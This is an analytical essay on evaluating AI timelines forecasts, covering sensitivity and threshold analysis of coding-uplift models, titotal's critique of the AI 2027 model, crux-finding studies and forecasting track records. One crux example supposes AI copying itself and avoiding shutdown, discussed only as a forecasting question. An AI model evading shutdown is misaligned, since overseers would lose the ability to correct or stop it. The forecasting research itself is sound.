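There was earlier evidence. In July, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was of similar quality, he found that every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagreed. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling researchers' speed makes overall progress 1.3 times as fast, which was already the top of the range Greenblatt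 expected for the year. In late September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. For a forecaster who had accepted that figure, METR's 1.7 was a modest change.

The criticism that forecasters were too slow is less fair to forecasts from the spring. Anthropic itself credited human researchers with the jump in capability at the time, and Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough to accelerate progress much. The benchmark trend was visible, but the evidence that AI had caused it was weak. The criticism is stronger for August, when forecasters had Kwa's analysis and Anthropic's public statement that AI was making its research significantly faster.

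The size of the November update should depend on how much of METR's report was new to the forecaster. Many of the benchmark scores had already appeared in system cards, so it would be a mistake to count them again. The main additions were the newer internal models, an outside assessment of private data, and the judgement that AI had caused most of the acceleration. That judgement matters most for a forecast of SAR, but METR was least able to support it in public.

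A forecaster's past revisions can show a tendency to react too little to evidence. Someone who updates correctly shouldn't be able to predict which way their probabilities will move next. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from 2030 in December 2025 to November 2027 by August 2026, and in November 2026 he also moved his SAR forecast earlier. We would expect repeated moves in the same direction from someone who changes too little each time, but a series of real surprises could also produce them, and a few revisions aren't enough to tell the difference.

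A forecaster's reaction to evidence is easier to judge if they described it beforehand. In April, Greenblatt said in the title of an essay for Redwood Research that he would radically shorten his timelines if Mythos had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. He doubted that it had. By his own formula, the 1.7-fold speed-up inferred in November implies staff working about 3.7 times as fast, so a large revision then would be close to what he had said he would do.

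## Testing and reporting sensitivity to assumptions

In his April essay, Greenblatt said which input his forecast depended on and roughly what value would change the forecast. Sensitivity analysis does this systematically, by changing a model's assumptions and recording how much its conclusions change. The simplest tests change a single number. More ambitious ones change all the numbers together, use another forecaster's inputs or replace the equations, and can reveal problems that the simple tests miss.

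### Changing one input, then two

Kokotajlo's three-parameter model of coding uplift is small enough to test by hand. Because it assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate, the wait for the Automated Coder (AC) is

months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

With the medians that Lifland and colleagues published for him in mid-August 2026, this gives 21 months, or May 2028. The table changes one input and keeps the other two at his medians.

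| Input | Kokotajlo's median | Changed to | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | 5 months | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| | | 7 months | February 2029 |
| Uplift today | 2 | 4 | September 2027 |
| | | 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift at AC | 20 | 10 | December 2027 |
| | | 40 | October 2028 |

Today's uplift moves the AC date most, but only because its range is so wide. The range runs from 1.2 to 4, roughly from the result of METR's experiment to that of a poll of Anthropic's staff. Uplift minus 1 grows 15-fold across that range, while the doubling time only doubles across its own, from 3.5 to 7 months. For errors of equal size, the doubling time matters more. A 10% error in it shifts the AC date by two months, while a 10% error in uplift minus 1 shifts the date by about three weeks. A ranking of inputs therefore means little unless their ranges are about equally plausible.

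Changing inputs singly also hides how they combine.

| Uplift today | Doubling in 3.5 months | Doubling in 5 months | Doubling in 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | February 2029 |
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 | June 2030 |

Changing one of these two inputs at a time produced dates spanning 20 months, from September 2027 to May 2029. Changing both at once widens the span to 37 months. A seven-month doubling time adds 8.5 months on its own and an uplift of 1.2 adds 11.6, but together they add almost 25, because a lower starting point requires more doublings and each doubling takes longer.

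Some cells in the table deserve more attention than others. Lifland and colleagues point out that distrusting the staff polls isn't enough reason to choose the bottom right corner, with low uplift and slow growth. Employees probably overstate their uplift, but the doubling time is still sound unless the overstatement has grown. If their reported value of uplift minus 1 is always five times the true value, a reported uplift of 4 means a true uplift of 1.6, and the doubling time is unchanged.

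Kokotajlo ran into a similar problem when he tested the full AI Futures Model in December 2025. His default settings, which assume that time horizons grow superexponentially, gave AC in 2029. Switching to exponential growth gave 2034 with everything else unchanged, or 2030 if he also used the recent doubling time of about four months. But he wasn't sure he should leave everything else unchanged. Someone who changes their mind about the shape of the curve may also want to change the time horizon they require for AC, since both depend on what they think a long time horizon means.

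### Finding the value that reverses a conclusion

Threshold analysis starts from a conclusion and looks for the input value that would overturn it. For example, the conclusion might be that AC will arrive before 2030, which was 40.5 months away in mid-August. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, this holds if the doubling time is below 9.5 months. That limit falls to 6.2 months if uplift today is only 1.2, and rises to 15 months if uplift is 4.

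The value one input would need to produce a given forecast is often easier to argue about than a distribution. Lifland's median for AC was January 2030. To get that date from Kokotajlo's model by changing only the doubling time, Lifland would have to set it to about nine and a half months, nearly twice Kokotajlo's value. Lifland's actual inputs differ in other ways too, but the calculation shows how large a disagreement a measurement would have to settle.

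A threshold doesn't measure how likely the input is to cross it, and it can make a conclusion look more robust than it is. For example, uplift at AC would have to exceed 275 to push AC past the end of 2029. The threshold is that high only because the model lets uplift grow from 20 to 275 in another 19 months. If growth slowed along the way, a much smaller error in the required uplift would be enough to push AC past that date.

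### Dividing up the variance

Monte Carlo simulation varies all the inputs at once, and Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the resulting uncertainty among them. An input's first-order index is the share of the variance in the output that would disappear, on average, if we learned that input's true value:

first-order index = Var(average wait for each value of the input) / Var(wait)

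Any variance in the output that the first-order indices don't account for comes from interactions between inputs. An input's total index is its first-order index plus the contributions of all the interactions it takes part in.

To apply this to the uplift model, we need distributions as well as medians. The table uses independent lognormal distributions, centred on Kokotajlo's medians, for the doubling time and for uplift minus 1, both today and at AC. The 80% ranges for uplift itself are 1.25 to 5 today and 10.5 to 39 at AC. The table compares a narrow and a wide range for the doubling time.

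| Source of variance in the AC date | Doubling time of 3.5 to 7 months | Doubling time of 2.5 to 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift today | 52% | 24% |
| Doubling time | 29% | 60% |
| Uplift at AC | 13% | 6% |
| Combinations | 5% | 10% |

The same analyst would recommend measuring today's uplift better with the narrow range, but tracking its growth with the wide one. Both ranges have the same median, and either would be easy to defend, since the polls alone imply about two months before any correction. Sobol indices rank the forecaster's stated uncertainties by importance, so an input the forecaster was overconfident about gets a low index and may be overlooked.

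The standard calculation also assumes that the inputs are independent, which is doubtful for two numbers that come partly from the same polls. And it works badly for dates with very long tails. If AC never arrives in some runs, the variance of the date is infinite. The analyst can instead divide up the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, such as whether AC arrives by 2030.

### Borrowing another forecaster's inputs

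Sampling inputs independently can produce combinations that nobody believes. Running the model on each forecaster's complete set of inputs avoids this, because each set at least reflects one forecaster's view of how the numbers fit together. The timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 came with three sets of inputs. Its two main authors, Nikola Jurkovic and Lifland, got medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, while the forecasting company FutureSearch got 2032 from the same equations.

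Swapping inputs one by one can then show where a disagreement comes from, though the share attributed to each input depends on the order. Suppose a colleague of Kokotajlo's thinks that uplift is 1.2 today and doubles every seven months, and their predicted dates are 25 months apart. If we swap uplift first, it accounts for 12 of those months and the doubling time for 13. If we swap the doubling time first, uplift accounts for 16 and the doubling time for 8.5. Both answers are valid, so a careful report gives both or their average.

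Three sets of inputs are only three opinions, often from people who talk to each other. The exercise also can't explain disagreement that lies outside the shared equations. In August, for example, part of the gap between Kokotajlo and Lifland came from adjustments they made after running the model.

### Replacing the equations

Even the uplift model, which has only one equation, could use different assumptions. Each assumption in the next table starts from an uplift of 2, growing at the current pace implied by Kokotajlo's medians, and requires an uplift of 20 for AC.

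| How uplift grows from now on | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| Uplift minus 1 doubles, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | February 2028 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every five months | May 2028 |
| Uplift itself grows exponentially | May 2029 |
| Uplift rises by the same amount every month | June 2037 |

Even a perfect measurement of today's uplift and its current growth couldn't distinguish between these rows. The technical workers METR surveyed in early 2026 expected their uplift to rise by less over the next year than it had over the last, so the last row is less far-fetched than it may look. Its steady growth is, if anything, faster than they expected. At the other end of the table, superexponential growth brings AC forward by only three months, which supports the authors' claim that this assumption matters less for uplift than for time horizons, where forecasters extrapolate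 over many more doublings.

Kokotajlo's uplift inputs also gave different dates in the small model and the full AI Futures Model. The full model, anchored to uplift, had a median of October 2027, seven months earlier than the small model's date. The AI Futures Project explains that in the full model the doubling time shrinks as AC approaches, and AI assistance changes the growth of effective compute. The full model also samples its inputs from distributions, so these structural differences may not explain the whole gap.

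Swapping one model structure for another is most informative when the replacement draws on different sources. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls Kwa's eight-parameter model a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so the two could share mistakes. The six methods in the AI Futures team's November update rely heavily on data from one company. If Naam is right that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can mark them right or wrong, then every structure that takes a benchmark as its input will be too optimistic about ordinary work, and swapping one for another won't reveal the error.

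### titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model

The best-known outside test of an AI timelines model is a long 2025 critique of *AI 2027*'s timelines forecast by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. After reading the forecast's code, titotal rebuilt its curves and compared them with past data. Most of the objections concern the model's structure.

The forecast gave a probability of 40% to 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then *n* doublings take

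*T* × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1

This never exceeds 10*T*, however large *n* becomes. With the central estimate of 4.5 months for the first doubling, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting level. The next table shows how long it takes to reach a time horizon of 1.5 working months, which Jurkovic required for a superhuman coder. The table leaves out any speed-up from AI doing research.

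| Time horizon at the start | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes (the model's value) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 4 minutes | 53 months | 32 months |
| 15 seconds | 71 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 206 months | 45 months |

The same formula also reduces the effect of disagreements about the time horizon required for a superhuman coder. Lifland required ten years, 80 times Jurkovic's figure. This delays the superhuman coder by 28 months on the exponential curve but by only eight on the superexponential curve.

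A Reddit user had tried the 15-nanosecond starting horizon in the full simulation. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still around the middle of 2026. Another reader who ran the code argued that the superexponential runs largely determined the early half of the distribution, so that neither current capabilities nor the level required made much difference there. Lifland first replied that medians of 2027 and 2035 were very different results. He was right about the median, and the example shows that changing an assumption can greatly shift one part of a forecast while barely moving another. He then conceded that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low. If AI had been that weak, he would have thought superexponential growth much less likely, but the code kept that probability fixed.

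Testing an unrealistic 15-nanosecond time horizon for AI in 2025 was useful because it showed that the starting horizon, one of the few inputs METR had measured, had little effect on the earliest dates. The 10% figure had a large effect, and the original model gave it a fixed value.

A commenter on the critique noticed another odd consequence of mixing the curves, which is that more uncertainty in the exponential inputs makes the overall median earlier. Superexponential runs nearly all finish before exponential ones. If each type makes up 45% of the total, the median falls among the fastest ninth of the exponential runs, and adding uncertainty makes those runs faster.

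titotal also checked the model against the past. Once the speed-up from AI research was included, the central superexponential curve missed METR's earlier measurements, and the central exponential curve matched them only loosely. Run backwards, the speed-up equation implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own guess was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. The equation made the whole pace of progress shrink as it went back in time, including the part due to people. A commenter suggested keeping human progress constant and letting only AI's contribution grow, which would have removed the problem.

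However, a better fit would not have settled the forecast. When titotal fitted two three-parameter superexponential curves to METR's data, they fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months.

The model's second method began with RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of machine learning research tasks. The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve with a guessed ceiling of 2.0 to estimate when AI would score 1.5, their estimate of the best human performance. They reported that ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference. titotal pointed out that all of these are above 1.5, and that with a ceiling of 1.4 AI would never reach 1.5. Testing only ceilings above 1.5 can't show that the conclusion is robust, although the forecasters had good reason to expect a high ceiling, since METR's reference solutions already scored 1.0 and the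 forecasters thought much better scores were possible. The simulation didn't use the fitted curve itself. It used dates the forecasters entered for this step, which Lifland said the curve had informed.

### What the authors accepted and what they defended

The AI Futures team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. It agreed to correct a widely shared graph that did not come from the model, to drop one of its arguments for superexponential growth, and to explain that even the "exponential" runs accelerate once AI helps with research. Lifland had already prepared a revised version, which gave the 10% figure a range and moved his medians to 2029 and 2030. The revised version still gave a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Lifland first wrote that the critique wouldn't move his overall median significantly, but later added that it plausibly could.

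The authors kept superexponential growth. Going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seems much easier to them than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, because the longer tasks demand few new skills. titotal doubted this, and asked what would let an AI system master 10,000-year tasks about five weeks after 1,000-year ones, when developers couldn't have gathered much new data or computing power. Lifland wrote that a forecaster who is very confident that growth isn't inherently superexponential should think a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 is much less likely, but still more than 10% likely if they accept the rest of the model.

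Readers needed information like that last result from the start. The authors have the better argument for modelling things nobody has measured, since leaving out a speed-up from AI research amounts to assuming that it is zero. On presentation, titotal has the better argument, because when a forecast depends so heavily on one judged curve, its summary should include that fact. The authors mentioned the curve mainly in supporting material, and Lifland accepted that they should perhaps have made it more prominent.

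### The December 2025 rebuild

In December 2025 the team replaced the *AI 2027* timelines model with the AI Futures Model, and the forecast date for full coding automation moved three to five years later. With Lifland's median inputs, the forecast for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The old model's exponential version gave September 2028, and measured from that date the shift is just over three years. The team estimated what caused the five-year shift.

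| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Other revised inputs, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

The first two rows account for three of the five years and are mainly changes to the equations. Only about 0.6 years came from new measurements showing that 80% time horizons were growing more slowly than Lifland had expected. The split could differ if the team made the changes in another order.

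The largest correction was to an assumption the authors hadn't realised they were making. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. The new model accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so a constant boost has a diminishing effect. The old model also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help along the way. Resampling the old model's parameters would not have exposed either problem. titotal ran that model backward and found that its speed-up equation gave implausible results for the past, which at least pointed to the right part of the model.

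Under the new model, the superhuman coder had only a 9% chance of arriving before the old model's median date, down from 50%, mostly because of improvements to the equations. Changes to inputs alone have shifted forecasts less. The AI Futures Project reports that in April 2026, new measurements and revised inputs moved Kokotajlo's median for AC by about a year and a half, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

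A better-structured model doesn't necessarily predict dates more accurately. The rebuild's largest effect was to lower the estimate of how much AI helps research before AC, but METR's November assessment suggests that AI was by then helping far more than the new model had predicted. The old model may have been closer on this point partly because some of its errors offset others. It was still right to allow for diminishing returns, but in doing so the authors may have set the early speed-up too low.

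### Sliders, tables and headline dates

The AI Futures Project's website lets visitors change the model's inputs and see how the forecast changes, and a separate small app does the same for the three-parameter model. The sliders let readers replace judgements they disagree with, which a static report can't do. They are less helpful to someone who doesn't know which of the 33 parameters to try. Most people will move one slider at a time and miss the effects of combinations, or stop once the model gives the date they expected. The website offers one structural choice, which is whether to locate AC using time horizons, uplift or revenue, but visitors can't add a factor that the equations leave out. The most damaging findings about the *AI 2027* model came from people who had its code.

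Parameter tables let readers compare forecasters quickly and check whether an input has changed since the last version, but they tend to give every input the same prominence. In the *AI 2027* material, the 10% shortening that controlled the early dates appeared among many less important numbers. The summary also left out the hand-entered date for RE-Bench, although a table elsewhere included it, and some readers thought the simulation used the fitted curve. A column showing the source of each value would have prevented the misunderstanding, and one showing its age would also help. In August 2026, Halstead noted that the model's projections of computing power and staff had not changed since the previous December.

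Single dates are the most widely repeated part of a forecast, and they leave out the most information. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported in January 2026 that the group had delayed its "doom timeline" and now predicted superintelligence for 2034. It quoted Kokotajlo as saying that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Most of the delay came from new equations, but a reader would naturally conclude that AI progress had disappointed. The date also gave no sense of the uncertainty, since Lifland's 80% range for AC at the time ran from mid-2027 to 2085. The original scenario was not a median forecast either. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median was already 2028, and Lifland's was later.

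By November 2026 the headline year was 2027 again, this time for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a more advanced milestone than AC. Someone who saw only the dates would not know that a change in the model's structure had moved the forecast one way and a new estimate of the pace of research had moved it back.

### What a reader needs to judge a forecast

A short report can avoid most of these problems by giving the source of each important input and the value at which the conclusion would change. For Kokotajlo's uplift model, this information fits in a small table.

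| Input | Median | Where it comes from | AC after 2029 if | AC before 2028 if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | 5 months | Anthropic staff polls, lengthened to reflect colleagues' views | above 9.5 months | below 3.9 months |
| Uplift today | 2 | Judgement, informed by an experiment, a staff poll and a private estimate | below 1.07 | above 2.9 |
| Uplift at AC | 20 | The full model's 32, lowered by judgement | above 275 | below 11 |

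The forecast of AC before 2030 looks fairly robust here as long as uplift minus 1 keeps growing exponentially, though modest changes to any of the three inputs could bring AC into 2027. The table needs a note beside it about this growth assumption, because steady rather than exponential growth in uplift would put AC in 2037 with the same starting values. For a model with 33 parameters, modellers could list the handful that change the result most and put the rest in an appendix, as long as they first test all 33 over ranges wide enough to include the values that critics favour.

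The source column is useful even when readers can't check the source. For example, the doubling time depends on comparing the median answer of 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool in September 2025 with an average over a broader group the following spring. Readers who know this can give the trend less weight. They have less information about METR's November estimate, which changed more forecasts than any other recent input. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of an intelligence explosion who wrote that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra, who is far from sceptical, also called for more and better concrete evidence. Forecasters who use the estimate can at least publish the date they would give without it.

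Which reversal matters depends on the decision. Zvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence won't arrive in 2027 or has no fallback for a later arrival. Someone following this advice has little reason to care whether the median is late 2027 or early 2029, but would need to know which inputs make the probability of arrival in 2027 negligible. A company choosing between a two-year and a five-year research project needs a different threshold from the same model, and can calculate it only if the forecaster has published the equations and inputs.

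## Finding predictions that separate the models and checking them

Sensitivity tests can show which assumption two forecasters disagree about. To find out who is right, the forecasters need an observation to which their models gave different probabilities in advance. Most AI news doesn't help, because nearly every forecaster expected some kind of progress.

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to a fast-growth and a slow-growth model of time horizons. The table uses invented probabilities for three results that might occur within a year.

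| Result | Probability under fast model | Probability under slow model | Weight on fast model if it happens | Weight on fast model if it doesn't | Average change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizons at least double | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% | 2.5 points |
| Horizons grow at least tenfold | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% | 20 points |
| Horizons grow at least a hundredfold | 4% | 1% | 80% | 49% | 1.5 points |

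Hundredfold growth has the highest likelihood ratio, 4 to 1, but it probably won't happen, and its absence would barely change the models' weights. Tenfold growth makes a far better question, even though its ratio is only 2 to 1. When two models start with equal weights, the average change in each weight is half the gap between the event's probabilities under the two models, so forecasters should choose questions where that gap is widest.

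Even close colleagues find it hard to identify predictions that separate their models. In August 2026, a reader asked the AI Futures team which milestones would settle the difference between Kokotajlo and Lifland. Lifland agreed that the persistent gap was "somewhat concerning" but didn't name a milestone. Curves fitted to their published dates put the chance of the Automated Coder (AC) arriving by the end of 2027 at about 54% for Kokotajlo and 20% for Lifland. That gap is wide enough for a good test, but AC is the event they are forecasting, so the result would come too late for anyone who has to choose between their forecasts now.

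### Organised searches for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for questions that separate rival views on a more distant event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. The search began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for four months. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

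In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100.

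The study scored each question in two ways. The value of information measures how much one person expects the answer to change their forecast. For example, someone might give a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. They would raise their forecast of catastrophe to 28% if it does and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. These average 20% when weighted by the probability of each answer. This was a fairly informative question by the study's standards. The value of discrimination measures how much closer the answer would bring two people's forecasts, on average.

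One of the best questions for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous capabilities of this kind by 2030. Learning the answer would reduce the disagreement between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. Questions about whether AI would raise economic growth in the near term, or write academic papers and popular apps on its own, were surprisingly uninformative to both groups.

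The debate changed the forecasts very little. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed.

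Part of the explanation is that someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of later raising that figure to 1%, because their possible future forecasts, weighted by probability, have to average out at the present one. The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. Little that happens before 2030 would settle which assumption is better.

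Forecasters who disagree about AC should find useful questions more easily, because their models make different predictions for the next few years. The participants in this study largely agreed about long-run capabilities, with both groups giving roughly a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100.

The study also found that one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own respected peers would change their minds. This makes it harder to use cruxes as independent evidence. If many people wait for their peers to change their minds first, a group could react slowly to evidence and then move all at once.

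In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to generate better questions through interviews. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would change their forecasts of human extinction from AI, and arranged the events in trees so that later questions could depend on earlier answers. The interviews produced 75 questions, and eight superforecasters then estimated how each possible answer would change their forecasts. The questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

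However, the popular questions were easy to beat, since the best of them provided only 0.28% as much information as knowing for certain whether AI would cause extinction. The best interview question due by 2030 provided 3.55%. It asked whether AI systems would cut large numbers of people off from things like their bank accounts, elections or housing. These scores also rely on eight people's quick guesses about how they would change their minds, and nobody can fully compare those guesses with how their views actually change before 2030.

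### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano had long argued for slow takeoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky for fast takeoff. In November 2021 they debated and looked for a prediction on which they differed. Christiano recorded the result in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% probability that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave 16%.

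A gold medal would therefore favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, and no gold would favour Christiano by 0.92/0.84, or 1.1 to 1. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take seven independent wins like Yudkowsky's. One commenter thought that even doubling the weight given to Yudkowsky was far too much, since neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano agreed that doubling was an unreasonable rule for other people.

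Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his views. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard (very abrupt) takeoff from 30% to 50%. By Bayes' rule, the second change implies that he gave gold about a 13% chance if takeoff was going to be hard and 6% if it wasn't. So by his own estimates, the bet was only a modest test of the larger disagreement.

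He thought a surprise in AI theorem proving would show little about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because there was hardly any trend to extrapolate and investment had been low. The pair had looked for better questions. Christiano offered a 25% chance that automation would make the economy grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Yudkowsky thought this less likely, but he could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

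In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* gives its score as 35 out of 42, enough for gold, and Google reported solving the same five problems. The terms needed interpretation because Yudkowsky's 16% was for the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano's 8% was for an AI built before the contest. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had said he would concede if there was a credible announcement of an AI built before 15 July. The market resolved to yes, and he confirmed the result.

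Yudkowsky won, but the medal was weaker evidence of a leap in ability than either man might have expected in 2021. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. The hardest of the five had a difficulty rating of 25, and in May Google's system had solved a problem rated 30. The sixth was rated 50, and neither system solved it. The bet was only on whether an AI would win gold, so its result didn't reflect how hard the solved problems were. By then, one commenter had lost track of which models of AI progress had led the two men to disagree.

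### How accurate the tournament's forecasters were

The 2022 tournament provides a broader record, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened.

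| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | – |

Rapid improvement in language models caused all four results, so they are not independent. Multiplying their ratios as if they were would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. Treating them as a single surprise gives a ratio closer to 3 to 1.

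The experts' advantage on AI also disappeared over the full set of questions, where they were almost exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. They had also expected more progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, and there they were less accurate. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Perhaps specialists are optimistic about their own technologies, and in AI that optimism happened to be right.

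Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that the median beat trend extrapolation. The algorithms benefited from questions about slow-moving variables and about unlikely events that didn't happen, so they might do worse during a takeoff. Still, anyone who builds an elaborate model should check that it predicts better than simple algorithms like these.

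Accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk, and the most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

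### Grading *AI 2027*

Researchers can grade a scenario by comparing its dated predictions with events. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. In August it raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The team puts AC in mid-2027 if events move at 75% of the scenario's pace, which implies that the scenario itself reaches AC about 20 months after its publication in April 2025. On that basis, a pace of 70% puts AC in about September 2027 and a pace of 90% in February 2027.

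The grade depends on which predictions count. By August, the team had dropped some older predictions about benchmark scores in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. It also left out the computing budget of the scenario's leading Chinese company for lack of data, and split its single estimate of research uplift into separate estimates for public and internal models.

Research uplift was well behind schedule, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. Suppose the scenario has uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.6, but the team now thinks it rose from 1.1 to 1.4. Uplift is then behind, at only a third of the way from 1.3 to 1.6, but calling this "33% of the predicted pace" is misleading because the gain is as large as predicted.

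The prediction about public awareness of AI had the largest error. The authors wondered whether they had picked a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A reader objected that their impression came from an unusual circle of people and deserved less trust than the survey. One author agreed that readers with no other information should trust the survey. The authors also considered leaving awareness out, which is sensible for a timelines estimate, but they did so after seeing the result, and the change would have raised the grade.

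A single pace figure also leaves out qualitative misses. In the scenario, China had consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign that this had happened. A grade from August 2026 also cannot test the scenario's most important claim, that progress accelerates sharply in 2027.

### What later inputs did to Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts

Cotra's *Biological Anchors* gave a median of around 2050 for transformative AI, while Sarma and colleagues put the date at around 2030 for compute-based models with updated trends. Assuming faster growth in effective compute is enough to produce a shift of this size. If transformative AI needed 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than was available in 2020, reaching that level would take 30 years at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year and ten years at 1.2.

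This error was about how fast effective compute would grow, which people could measure as the years passed. Correcting it doesn't test the report's main judgement about how much computation transformative AI requires. If the anchors are too low, the updated date of 2030 could turn out to be less accurate than the original.

Davidson's 2021 base-rate forecast can rise or fall as years pass without general AI, depending on how he counts trials. If each calendar year is a trial, starting in 1956 with a first-year chance of 1 in 10, the chance of general AI by the end of 2036 was 18% at the end of 2020. Six more years without it lower that chance to 11%. If each trial is instead a 1% increase in computing power, sustained rapid growth means many more trials each year and can raise the forecast over the same six years.

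In the November 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues, Davidson's simple model put superintelligence about a year away if better software alone can sustain an explosion. This figure assumes that the explosion happens and covers a different interval from his 2023 estimate of about three years for takeoff, so the two figures don't show that his estimate has fallen.

### Nineteen months of revisions

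The AI Futures authors have published forecasts for several milestones, some straight from a model and some after adjustment. The table keeps them apart.

| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Median from the model | Final median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | December 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | AC | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | AC | 2029 | 2030 |
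| April 2026 | Lifland | AC | – | mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | – | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | AC | earlier than his final date | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | December 2027 | November 2027 |
| November 2026 | All authors | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | February 2027 (filtered runs) | likely in 2027 |

Lifland's final view moved later by more than two years between April and December 2025, even though AC is a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder. It then moved earlier three times. The November forecast is for a harder milestone than AC, so the change was larger than the difference between the dates. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

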